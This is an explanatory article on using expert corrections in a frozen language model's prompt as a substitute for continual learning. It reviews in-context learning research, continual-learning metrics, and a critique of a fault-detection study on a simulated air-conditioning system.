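# Expert corrections in the prompt as a substitute for continual learning

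## How a correction loop works when the weights stay fixed

A correction loop is a way to improve a language model's answers without retraining it. An expert corrects an answer, and the correction goes into the text that the model receives with later questions. The method is useful because deployed models do not normally learn from their work. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, which usually stop changing at release. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from October 2026, describes deployed models as largely static, with a fixed cutoff date for what they know. A December 2025 essay by Letta, a company that works on memory for AI agents, names a notable exception, the code-completion model in the editor Cursor, which keeps training on feedback from its users. Nearly all other models will repeat a mistake after an expert corrects it, because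 the correction does not change their weights.

One remedy is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training, usually on examples of one task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the typical requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, which is a lot for an expert who corrects a dozen answers a day. Training on new material can also damage performance on the old. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, describes this problem at Bosch, where prediction models had to handle 25 product configurations over five years, and learning a new configuration could worsen predictions for machines still running on earlier ones. Continual learning means improving over such a sequence of tasks or changing data while keeping what was learned earlier. Methods designed for it cut the cost-related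 indicators at Bosch by more than 40% relative to alternatives that included plain fine-tuning, but they need access to the weights and someone to run the training.

It is hard to find where the weights store a particular fact, let alone delete it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives this and the cost of updates as the reasons most deployed agents keep what they learn in stores that people can inspect.

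The correction loop changes the prompt, which is the text a model receives for one answer, and leaves the weights alone. The prompt has to fit in the context window, the maximum length of text the model can take in at once. Examples or instructions in the prompt often change a model's answers without changing its weights. This effect is called in-context learning, and the correction loop depends on it. According to *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, most work on adapting language-model agents now changes the prompt and assumes that the weights are frozen.

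### The loop, step by step

One round of the loop, or cycle, runs as follows.

1. The model receives a prompt with the task instructions and a new case, and answers.
2. An expert reviews the answer. If it is wrong, the expert states the right one, with or without an explanation.
3. The system stores the case, the model's answer and the correction.
4. When the next case arrives, the system selects stored corrections that may help with it.
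5. The system builds a new prompt from the instructions, the selected corrections and the new case, and the model answers again.

In symbols, let $x_t$ be the case at cycle $t$, $I$ the instructions, $M_t$ the collection of past corrections, $S$ the procedure that selects from it, and $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$. The answer and the updated collection are then

$$y_t = f_\theta\big(I,\; S(M_t, x_t),\; x_t\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(x_t, y_t, c_t)\},$$

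where $c_t$ is the expert's correction. The collection $M$ carries a time index and $\theta$ does not. Everything the system learns has to pass through $M$ and then through the prompt.

An invented example makes this concrete. A software company wants a model to sort support tickets into queues, and an expert relabels the ones that go astray. In the first cycle there are no corrections yet, and the full prompt is:

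```
Assign the support ticket to one queue: Billing, Technical or Account.

Ticket: The app crashed at checkout and charged me twice.
Queue:
```

Suppose the model answers "Technical", a fair guess for a crash. The expert changes the label to "Billing" and gives no reason. The second prompt carries that correction:

```
Assign the support ticket to one queue: Billing, Technical or Account.

Corrections to earlier answers:
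1. Ticket: The app crashed at checkout and charged me twice.
   Wrong queue: Technical. Right queue: Billing.

Ticket: The app crashes when I open my invoice.
Queue:
```

Several rules fit this one correction. Perhaps double charges belong in Billing, or everything to do with payment does, or even all crashes. The model has no way to tell which rule the expert had in mind. Suppose it now answers "Billing". That is wrong again, and this time the expert adds an explanation, so the third prompt reads:

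```
Assign the support ticket to one queue: Billing, Technical or Account.

When the weights stay fixed, an expert's corrections to the model's earlier answers go into the prompt, where the model can use them for later answers. For example, suppose a model that routes support tickets sent "The app crashed at checkout and charged me twice" to Technical, and "The app crashes when I open my invoice" to Billing. The prompt would then list both tickets with the wrong queue and the right one, which is Billing for the first and Technical for the second. A correction can also include a reason. For the second ticket, the reason is that Billing only handles cases where money has moved.

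Ticket: The app froze during my upgrade, but the fee left my bank account.
Queue:
```

Both corrected tickets mention a crash and concern payment, yet they went to different queues, so neither feature determines the right queue. The expert's reason identifies the feature that does. A capable model should now answer "Billing" for a ticket that doesn't closely resemble either of the earlier ones. If someone deletes the two corrections, however, the model will presumably send the double charge to "Technical" again.

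### Where the corrections go when there are many

With two corrections there is nothing to select. With five thousand there is, and designs differ mainly in how they handle this.

The simplest correction loop appends every correction to the prompt. Letta put the context windows of leading models at 200,000 to 1 million tokens (words or word fragments). At about 50 tokens per ticket correction, the smaller window would hold about 4,000 corrections. The practical limit comes earlier, because the model has to process the whole list for every new ticket, and both Letta and Dorovatas and colleagues note that answers get worse as the context grows. When the list is full, the system has to evict old corrections to make room for new ones.

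A second design keeps the corrections in a memory store, a database outside the model. For each new case, the system retrieves the few corrections most relevant to it and puts only those into the prompt. The store can grow far beyond the context window, but the quality of the answer now depends on how well the search finds the relevant corrections.

The remaining option is to have a model turn corrections into distilled rules, which are general instructions that apply beyond the case that prompted them. Our two ticket corrections might become "Send a ticket to Billing only if money has moved." This rule is shorter and more general than the original corrections, but it may be wrong in ways they were not, for instance if Billing also handles requests for a new invoice address.

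| Design | Where the learned state lives | How a lesson can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Append every correction | In the prompt | Eviction, or neglect in a long context |
| Store and retrieve | In the memory store, with a few items copied into each prompt | The search misses it |
| Distil into rules | In the text of the rules, which sit in the prompt or in a store | The rule omits a detail or covers too much |

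Real systems combine these approaches, and in all of them the learned state is text that a person can read, edit and restore from a backup. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in agents, describes the central tradeoff between external memory and edits to the weights. External memory takes more computation per query, while an edit to the weights takes little computation to use afterwards but leaves no record of which fact it overwrote.

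### Early systems

The correction loop descends from few-shot prompting, which Brown and colleagues made widely known with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They put worked examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in a window of 2,048 tokens, and let the model continue the pattern without updating its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with instructions alone to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. But a person chose those examples beforehand, and the prompt did not grow with use or contain any record of the model's own errors.

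In *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 stated how it understood each question along with its answer. If the understanding was wrong, the user said so in plain words ("I want a synonym"), and the system stored that feedback with the question. For each later question, the system searched for a similar stored question and, if the match was close enough, attached the old feedback to the new question. This differs slightly from an expert's correction, since the user only has to know what they meant and may not know the right answer.

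The experiments compared appending feedback to the prompt with retrieving it. On five kinds of vocabulary question (synonyms, antonyms, homophones, definitions and example sentences), GPT-3 alone identified which kind was wanted 37% of the time. Appending the most recent feedback, up to the limit of the window, raised this to 80%. Retrieval raised it to 98%, at about a third of the cost of the longer prompts. Retrieval had no such advantage on word-scrambling puzzles, where it scored 90% and appending scored 91%.

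The 98% figure measures how often the model understood the question, although Madaan and colleagues report that when it did, its answer was almost always right. Because there were only five kinds of question, one stored clarification could apply to a large share of later questions. Clarifications could not be reused as widely for moral judgments about everyday situations, and the gains there were smaller. Scores rose from 48.3 to 60.0 when the feedback named a moral category, and from 34.4 to 45.2 when it was free text. With free-text feedback, an off-the-shelf search method reached only 38.5, so more than half of the improvement came from a better search method. The users in all these tests were simulated, with feedback drawn from the datasets. Madaan and colleagues expected the memory to serve as a buffer between rounds of retraining, a week to several months apart, and to collect material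 for the next round. They did not propose it as a permanent replacement for training.

A year later the same idea did much less for translation. In *Human-in-the-loop Machine Translation with Large Language Model*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 draft a translation from German into English, retrieved similar earlier drafts with instructions for revising them, and asked the model to improve its draft. A program generated the "human" feedback by listing the word edits that separated each old draft from a reference translation. On computing texts the plain draft scored 34.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with the reference. With one retrieved example the score fell to 29.0, and with three it was 32.6. It reached 35.2 only after the model also compared the draft with the revision and kept the better one. With that step, gains in the other four subject areas were under one point. Yang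 and colleagues suspect that a small store returned irrelevant examples. A list of word edits without reasons is probably also a poor correction.

Distilled rules have also had mixed early results. In *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate questions into database queries, while a second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the correct query, played the expert. After each success, the system stored the question and query and, in some versions, a general lesson distilled from the exchange. Adding these lessons lowered accuracy on new questions from 47.0% to 43.7% for a simple agent with a fixed prompt template, but raised it from 49.4% to 50.8% for an agent that could decide step by step what to look up.

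### What a substitute for continual learning has to do

At a minimum, a corrected mistake should stay corrected when the same case returns, which a plain lookup table could achieve. Generalising to cases the expert has never seen is harder. Cook and colleagues' best agent improved from 32.9% to 81.7% on questions for which it had already received feedback, but only from 32.4% to 51.3% on new questions about the same databases. Even on the questions with feedback, its recall was imperfect, since it had reached 91.3% on them while the simulated expert was helping.

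A substitute must also keep its old lessons as new ones arrive. It must follow data drift, which is a change over time in the inputs or in the right answers. For the ticket sorter, that could be a new product or a merger of two queues. And it must keep doing all this indefinitely. Dorovatas and colleagues doubt that a frozen model can follow drift or keep working this way indefinitely. They argue that it cannot adapt to fundamental shifts in the data, and that an external store must either grow without bound or compress its contents and risk losing something important.

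Continual learning has standard measures for part of this. Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on earlier tasks after the system adapts to later ones. Forward transfer is a gain on unseen tasks from earlier learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, derived both from one table. The table comes from dividing the work into $K$ stages, each with its own test set, and testing the system on every set after each stage. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on stage $j$ after learning stage $i$.

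Their definition of forward transfer used a randomly initialised network as the baseline, which makes little sense for a language model that arrives already trained. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) therefore adds a row 0 for the model before any update, and allows an "update" to be a change to the weights, the prompt or an external memory. Backward transfer (BWT) and forward transfer (FWT) are then

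$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\big(R_{K,j} - R_{j,j}\big), \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\big(R_{j-1,j} - R_{0,j}\big).$$

BWT compares the final accuracy on each stage with the accuracy just after learning it, and a negative value means forgetting. FWT compares the accuracy on each stage just before learning it with that of the untouched model. Here are made-up figures for a ticket sorter over three months:

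| Accuracy (%) on tickets from | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any corrections | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| After January's corrections | 85 | 60 | 52 |
| After February's | 80 | 88 | 58 |
| After March's | 74 | 84 | 86 |

The score on January's tickets falls from 85 to 74 and the score on February's from 88 to 84, so backward transfer (BWT) is (−11 − 4)/2 = −7.5 points. Before anyone corrected a ticket from the month in question, February's score had risen 5 points and March's had risen 8, so forward transfer (FWT) is (5 + 8)/2 = +6.5 points.

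Backward transfer (BWT) can be nonzero even if the weights never change, because a later prompt can lack an old lesson or contain something that conflicts with it. In one test in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a method that only rewrote the system prompt gained almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology.

The matrix assumes that the answers in the old test sets are still right, but drift can make them wrong. If the company merges its Billing and Account queues in March, a system that follows the change will score worse on January's tickets, and BWT will count the drop as forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* avoids this problem by comparing monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and testing separately on facts that changed and facts that stayed the same. A good learner should revise its answers about the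 changed facts and keep its answers about the others.

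## What surveys of in-context learning establish

A correction loop can only work if text in the prompt changes the model's answers the way the expert intended. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on in-context learning, where the text is usually a handful of labelled examples. The standard overview is *A Survey on In-context Learning* by Dong, Li and colleagues, who posted the first draft at the end of 2022 and have revised it several times since. Many of the experiments it reviews used GPT-2 and GPT-3, so their numbers are out of date, though some of the findings still hold.

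Dong and colleagues define in-context learning as a choice among candidate answers. The model $\mathcal{M}$ receives a query $x$ and a context $C$, gives each candidate $y_j$ a score, and returns the candidate with the highest one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_j \in Y} f_{\mathcal{M}}(y_j, C, x), \qquad C = \{I,\; s(x_1, y_1), \dots, s(x_k, y_k)\}.$$

Here $I$ is an optional instruction and $s$ turns an example into text. In a correction loop, the selected corrections replace the $k$ examples. But $C$ has no time index. Someone assembles it once and never adds the model's answers to it. The examples also contain only right answers, whereas a correction usually records the model's wrong answer too, and sometimes a reason.

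### Choosing, writing and ordering the examples

A common way to choose examples is to take those most similar to the new case. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, used a smaller model, called an encoder, to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then put the examples nearest to the new case into the prompt. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 scored 46% with the ten nearest examples and 31% with the ten farthest. On film reviews, accuracy averaged 88.0% with three random examples and was 92.0% with the three nearest.

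Liu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 was needed at all by simply choosing the most common label among the nearest examples. This method was right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance, so GPT-3 was doing more than copying the label of the closest match. With an encoder trained on similar reviews, however, the same method reached 92.5%, and GPT-3 added only one percentage point. A good enough search can therefore provide most of the accuracy, which fits the gains that MemPrompt got from a better search method.

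Dong and colleagues ran their own comparison of three selection methods, with eight examples per prompt and five datasets. Average accuracy with GPT-2 ranged from 34.9% to 54.4% depending on the method. With an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the range was only 70.5% to 71.5%. Selection may still matter for newer models, because the comparison had no random baseline and used tasks that a capable model can largely do unaided. Even a capable model cannot apply a company's private rule about invoices if the search misses the correction that contains it.

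The wording of examples matters as well. On maths problems and other reasoning tasks, a question and answer alone may not be enough to learn from, and adding the intermediate steps helps. Dong and colleagues also cite evidence that models can write a task instruction, the simplest form of a distilled rule, from a few examples.

A surprising early result was that the order of the examples in a prompt can greatly change accuracy. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models the same four examples in all 24 possible orders. On a sentiment task, some orders gave accuracy above 85% and others about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding examples raised accuracy but did not remove the differences between orders. Good orders also did not carry over between models. For example, one that scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2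 scored 51.6% with the next size down. With most bad orders, the model gave nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues therefore had the model generate some test inputs of its own, and kept the orders that produced balanced or less overconfident predictions on them. This gave a 13% relative improvement across eleven classification tasks.

The effect of example order persists, but it is much smaller. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5-nano, on ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and about 2.3 across different sets. Good orders still did not transfer between two sets of maths problems. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the selection of examples as the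 most critical factor. Both can be right, because Li and colleagues picked their sets at random and so did not measure how much a good search would add.

A two-point change in accuracy makes little difference to a user but can distort a measurement of learning, because each cycle of a correction loop changes both the content and the order of the prompt. Unless the experimenter has tried several orders, a two-point rise between cycles could come from the new order alone.

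### Can a corrected label teach anything?

Having an expert correct the labels in a prompt is worthwhile only if the labels affect the model's answers, and in 2022 there was good evidence that they hardly did.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 examples in the prompt and replaced their labels with random ones. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, although the two largest models ran on only six of the datasets. For nearly all models, scores fell by at most 5 points, and the average drop was 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In some setups, examples with only wrong labels kept more than 90% of the benefit of having examples. Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points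 in most setups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label.

Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly indicate what the inputs look like, which labels exist and what format to use, and that the model already learned during training which label goes with which input. If this were all that examples did, changing "Technical" to "Billing" on a support ticket would do little more than indicate that a Billing queue exists.

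The data already contained exceptions. On a financial sentiment dataset, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the experiments and found that models were sensitive to labels in some settings. Random labels are also a weak test of learning because they contain no rule to learn, so a model that ignores them may just be ignoring noise.

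In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the prompt's examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. The examples therefore followed a consistent rule that contradicted the model's training. Answers were scored against the original labels, so a model that follows the examples should score well below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' accuracy barely changed, and that of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. When the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot.

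One result suggests that training a model to follow instructions can make it resist some corrections in the prompt. This is a problem for correction loops because deployed assistants have normally had such training. When the labels in the prompt's examples were flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but that of Flan-PaLM, its instruction-trained version, never fell clearly below chance. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", so it could learn a new label but resisted reversing a familiar one. Not all instruction-trained models show this resistance, and text-davinci-002 is an exception.

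Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, attribute most of the disagreement to experimental design. They measured the probability a model gives to the right label, which can fall far before the answer changes, and they tried every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. Random labels made performance worse in nearly every case where a model could do the task at all. Min and colleagues had looked only at final answers, mostly with 16 examples and small models, and some of their tasks were ones where the models did little better than guessing. To rule out prior knowledge, Kossen and colleagues also asked models which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. No training data could have contained the answer, yet all but one of the models beat chance.

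They also disagree with Wei and colleagues. In their tests, even fairly small models shifted towards flipped labels, while large models never became as confident in flipped labels as in normal ones, however many examples they saw. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as examples accumulated.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models gave the flipped label about 52% of the time, which suggests confusion more than refusal. The paper's "semantic override rate" of exactly zero does not by itself reopen the question for small models, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can do that on a two-way task with every label flipped.

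Models can learn from corrected labels, and the effect generally grows with model size and the number of examples. It is weakest when the correction contradicts the label's usual meaning. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones, so a company with an unusual rule for its Billing queue might get better results by renaming the queue "Queue 7". These experiments used much older or smaller models than the best current ones, so how strongly the best current models resist such corrections is an open question.

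Another of their experiments resembles criteria drift. They switched from normal to flipped labels halfway through the prompt, or from flipped to normal. After equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, predictions leaned towards the more recent rule. This helps a loop that puts the newest correction nearest the question, but the old examples still had some influence.

### What it costs to keep lessons in text or in weights

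Dong and colleagues list three main challenges. Examples take computing power and space in the context window, good labelled examples are scarce for many languages and tasks, and adding more examples does not always help and can hurt. Space is less of a problem now that windows are hundreds of times larger than GPT-3's. Scarcity remains a problem for a correction loop, where every example takes an expert's time.

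The computing burden also remains, and it is the main argument for the alternative in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, October 2026). The survey covers memory in the form of extra weights or similar numbers that plug into the model while it answers. The original weights can stay frozen, so this approach falls between prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. The survey rates the computing requirements roughly as follows.

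| Where the lesson is kept | Cost of adding it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | No training | The model must process it again for later queries, and long text fills the window |
| Extra weights generated during use | Medium | They usually last for one request or session |
| A running memory that changes with each token | Low per token | New entries can overwrite old ones |
| Extra weights trained before deployment | High, but paid once | New lessons need more training |

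These grades are qualitative because the underlying papers rarely report comparable measurements. Huang and colleagues still recommend text where people need exact quotations, a record of sources, or the ability to delete or revise particular items. Expert corrections need most of these, since experts make mistakes and change their minds. Storing corrections as text makes it possible to record their sources but doesn't guarantee that a system will do so. Huang and colleagues note that current memory systems do not record where an entry came from, so information from an untrusted source can later be retrieved as trusted knowledge.

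*Learning to Remember* (2026) describes much the same trade-off as *Always-On Agents*, but the surveys draw the boundary between the two kinds of memory differently. A model builds a cache of intermediate results while it reads a prompt. *Learning to Remember* counts this cache as memory inside the model, while Huang and colleagues count it as text. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) largely avoids the issue by describing every mechanism by what it stores, when it updates and how long it keeps things.

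For agents, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark with its own review of learning methods, puts both routes into one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

Experience $e_n$ can change the weights $\theta$, the stored state $s$ outside the model, or both. In a correction loop it changes only $s$.

### From one prompt to repeated correction

Research on in-context learning shows that labelled examples can change a model's answers within one prompt. For a correction loop to work, the benefit must also last over many cycles as corrections of the model's own mistakes accumulate.

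Dong and colleagues do not review evidence on repeated correction by an expert. The closest finding they report is that examples in the prompt can revise outdated or incorrect facts, with higher success rates than methods that edit the weights. One sentence in an appendix also covers ICL-D3IE, a related method that extracts information from documents and updates its examples over several rounds. Huang and colleagues discuss repeated updates to memory, but not repeated corrections from an expert. *In-Context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) are more specialised surveys of how to retrieve examples and how their quality affects the answers.

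Liu, Lu, Min, Wei and their colleagues all took examples from finished datasets, and none fed a model's errors back into its prompt. Extrapolating from their results to expert corrections is risky, because corrections come only from cases the model got wrong and so overrepresent hard and unusual ones. Corrections also arrive in an order that nobody chose, and they may contradict each other if the expert's standard changes.

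*Continual Learning Exam* points out that most agent benchmarks also score each task separately and so cannot show improvement over time. Its test has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The weights stay frozen, but agents keep their notes and skills from task to task. Across 17 setups, feedback after a failed attempt and one chance to revise raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. That gain reflects both the feedback and the second try, and each extra pass also gives the agent another level to attempt. The feedback came from a grading agent that followed criteria written by experts, so no expert corrected the agent's work during the test.

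## A simulated fault detector that did not improve with feedback

In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues at Hitachi America used models to monitor a simulated air-conditioning system for faults. They fed the models' own errors back into the prompts, cycle after cycle. In most set-ups the corrections did not help, and accuracy fell and stayed low.

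### The simulator and the loop

The simulator produces hourly readings for nine sensors: outdoor and indoor temperature, the temperature of the supply and return air, airflow, cooling output, compressor power, and the pressure of the refrigerant as it enters and leaves the compressor. A fault has a strength $F(t) = S \cdot f(t)$, where $S$ is its severity and $f$ describes its onset, which can be sudden or gradual. The loop test used only one fault, a blocked filter, which changes three readings:

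$$Q_{air} \to Q_{air}(1 - 0.4F), \qquad T_{return} \to T_{return} + 2.0F, \qquad P_{comp} \to P_{comp}(1 + 0.15F).$$

At $F = 1$, airflow drops by 40%, the return air warms by two degrees and the compressor draws 15% more power. These readings also change during normal operation. In the sample outputs, airflow is 200 when the system is idle and 1000 in a busy but healthy hour, so a 40% drop is weak evidence of a fault unless the detector also accounts for the system's load.

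GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano had to decide whether the latest hour was anomalous. They received the recent history as a raw table, as summary statistics (such as the mean, quartiles and trend), or as both.

To test the loop, Lee and colleagues simulated 20 days of hourly data. Blocked filters recurred regularly at first, each for a day at most, followed by a long fault-free stretch and one last fault. The loop used the simplest design, which appends every correction. After each cycle, the program added the model's predictions and the true labels to the next prompt. The simulator supplied these labels in place of the expert.

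### Accuracy by cycle

Accuracy fell in the early cycles and stayed low. For a while from cycle 4, there were no faults, but most set-ups kept reporting them, so accuracy was close to zero. Lee and colleagues interpreted this as growing confusion in response to repeated faults.

GPT-4o with only raw data was the exception. Its accuracy also fell at first, but it began to recover in cycle 4 and climbed back to 100%. It then classified the last fault as normal operation. Lee and colleagues suspect it was matching patterns in the recent history rather than learning from the feedback.

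A score of 100% is easy to get in a fault-free stretch, since a detector that never raises an alarm gets it too. The results look a lot like those of two detectors that ignore the sensors altogether:

| Detector | Accuracy when a share $p$ of hours is faulty | Accuracy with no faults | Last fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports a fault | $p$ | 0% | Caught |
| Never reports a fault | $1 - p$ | 100% | Missed |
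| Most set-ups | Falls, then stays low | Near 0% | Not described |
| GPT-4o on raw data | Falls | Rises to 100% | Missed |

Even the early fall in accuracy could have happened without any change in the models. If a detector flags every hour as faulty, its accuracy in each cycle equals the share of hours that are faulty, so its accuracy drops whenever faults become rarer.

### Detectors that flag nearly every hour

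A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that the models did flag nearly every hour. It used ten days of data with three kinds of fault and no feedback. As a baseline, Lee and colleagues wrote a simple statistical rule that flags a window of readings if any sensor leaves its normal range, varies unusually or shifts suddenly. The rule flagged every faulty hour, a recall of 1.00. Its precision (the share of alarms that were right) and accuracy were both 0.73.

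That combination gives the rule away. Let $\pi$ be the share of hours with a fault and $\varphi$ the share of hours that are false alarms. If the detector misses no fault, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \varphi}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \varphi.$$

Setting the two equal gives $\varphi(1 - \pi - \varphi) = 0$, so either there are no false alarms or $\varphi = 1 - \pi$. No false alarms would make precision 1 instead of 0.73, so $\varphi = 1 - \pi$, which means every healthy hour is a false alarm. The rule therefore flagged every hour, and 0.73 is the share of hours with a fault. Rounding in the published figures allows for at most about 2% of hours without an alarm.

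The language models came close to the same result. GPT-4o with a 48-hour window, for example, had a recall of 1.00 and a precision and accuracy of 0.72. For other set-ups, the share of healthy hours wrongly flagged can be calculated from the published scores. Healthy hours make up 0.27 of all hours, and those correctly called "normal" make up accuracy minus 0.73 times recall. The remaining healthy hours were wrongly flagged.

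| Detector (36-hour window) | Faulty hours flagged | Healthy hours flagged (derived, approximate) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical rule | 100% | 100% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, statistics | 99% | 97% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, statistics | 99% | 97% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, raw data | 91% | 90% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, raw data plus a raw healthy sample | 84% | 79% | 0.79 |

A useful detector would flag a much larger share of faulty hours than of healthy ones, and none of these set-ups does. Lee and colleagues prefer F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because accuracy can look good when a model overpredicts the more common class. But F1 has the same problem here. Faults occur in 73% of hours, so always answering "fault" gives an F1 of about 0.84. Their finding that summary statistics work better than raw data is therefore weak. The statistics mostly made GPT-4.1-nano answer "fault"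 more often, and the set-up with the lowest F1 separated faulty hours from healthy ones slightly better than the others did.

The models' explanations are consistent with this. In one false alarm, the model described an airflow of 1000 as far above the previous maximum, which was also 1000. In one correct alarm, part of the evidence the model gave was that the outdoor temperature had risen.

If the models also began the loop test by flagging nearly everything, most set-ups kept doing so, while GPT-4o on raw data switched to flagging almost nothing. This is an inference from a different dataset, with different faults and no feedback in the prompt. The detection table also has no results for GPT-4o on raw data alone. Counting false alarms and missed faults separately in each cycle would show whether the inference is correct.

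### Copying the commonest label

GPT-4o may have switched because language models tend to repeat the most common label in their examples, and during the fault-free stretch more and more of the true labels in its prompt were "normal".

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave each of six models eight short descriptions labelled "cat" or "dog". With balanced labels, the models correctly labelled 51% to 86% of new dog descriptions. When all eight labels were "cat", accuracy fell to 12% or less. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, still got 42% right with seven "cat" labels, but none with eight. In one of the smaller models, the middle layers still encoded the right answer, but later layers overrode it. The six models had at most 8 billion weights and had not been trained to follow instructions. In one instruction-trained model, using the normal chat format reduced the drop in accuracy to 18 percentage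 points.

*BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for GPT-4o too. The study asked GPT-4o and two other commercial models to diagnose skin lesions and chest X-rays, and varied how many of the examples in the prompt were positive. GPT-4o predicted the disease more often when more of the examples were positive, and the relationship was mostly close to linear. The main exceptions were two chest X-ray tests in which every example was positive. Those tests most resemble a long run of "normal" labels, since all the examples share one label, so the study is least informative about the situation that matters most here.

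Some of this behaviour is reasonable, since a good detector should need somewhat stronger evidence to raise an alarm after a week without faults. But this detector apparently needed more evidence than a blocked filter could provide.

The other set-ups kept reporting faults while the true labels were "normal", so copying those labels cannot explain their output. But their prompts also contained their own earlier predictions, most of which were "fault". They may have copied those, or ignored the feedback altogether. This experiment does not isolate the effect of showing a model its own errors.

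### What the test left out

The most serious gap is that Lee and colleagues did not run the same 20 days without feedback as a control, so we cannot tell whether the corrections lowered accuracy, raised it or had no effect. The first cycle cannot serve as a control because it covers different hours with a different share of faults.

The paper also reports no repeated runs. The experiment used one prompt per setting, one sequence of faults, and the default sampling settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers. Only one curve shows GPT-4o's recovery on raw data. The paper prints the detection prompt but not the version with feedback, so it is unclear whether each past label came with its readings. Without the readings, the model would have had only a list of labels to learn from. The code and data are public, so someone could check this and add the missing control.

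The loop had no retrieval, and the simulated expert gave labels without reasons. Another experiment in the paper suggests that reasons might have helped. In that experiment, the models had to name the fault, and the prompt described each one. For example, it said that a blocked filter means less airflow, warmer return air and more compressor power. With these descriptions, a single GPT-4o classifier reached a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.76. Only about 29% of the labels were positive, so it did better than guessing. GPT-4.1-nano did much worse. When three copies each looked for one fault, precision and accuracy were both about 0.29 and recall was at least 0.95, so they too flagged almost everything. The detection prompt listed only generic warning signs, such as sudden spikes. An expert who explained the first missed blockage could have supplied the missing description.

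Both models are old by late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.1-nano in April 2025. Unlike reasoning models, neither works through a problem at length before answering, and Lee and colleagues note that they did not test reasoning models. The study is good evidence that simply appending labels to the prompt in a loop can fail on sensor data, but poor evidence about what current models can do with better corrections.

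### Later loops that did improve

Several 2026 experiments got better results from feedback on sequences of data or on faults, and none simply appended labels to a table of numbers.

Lu, Tamo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-RNN*, had a frozen model keep a short written memory. After each prediction, the model saw the true answer and rewrote the memory, correcting whatever had turned out to be wrong. They argue that a prompt that only grows keeps old mistakes in view, and that later evidence often fails to override them. The Hitachi prompts, which kept every wrong prediction, had this weakness. Here are the results for one of their ten models, Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights:

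| What the model sees | Next diagnosis correct | Weather summary correct | Error on share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 34% | 76% | 1.402 |
| All past observations | 45% | 78% | 1.386 |
| Growing list of summaries | 50% | 82% | 1.264 |
| Memory rewritten after feedback | 64% | 82% | 1.186 |

The gain was largest for hospital records, which are mostly text and medical codes. On weather data, rewriting did no better than a growing list of summaries. The other methods received past observations but no feedback on past predictions, so some of the gain may come from having the right answers rather than from rewriting.

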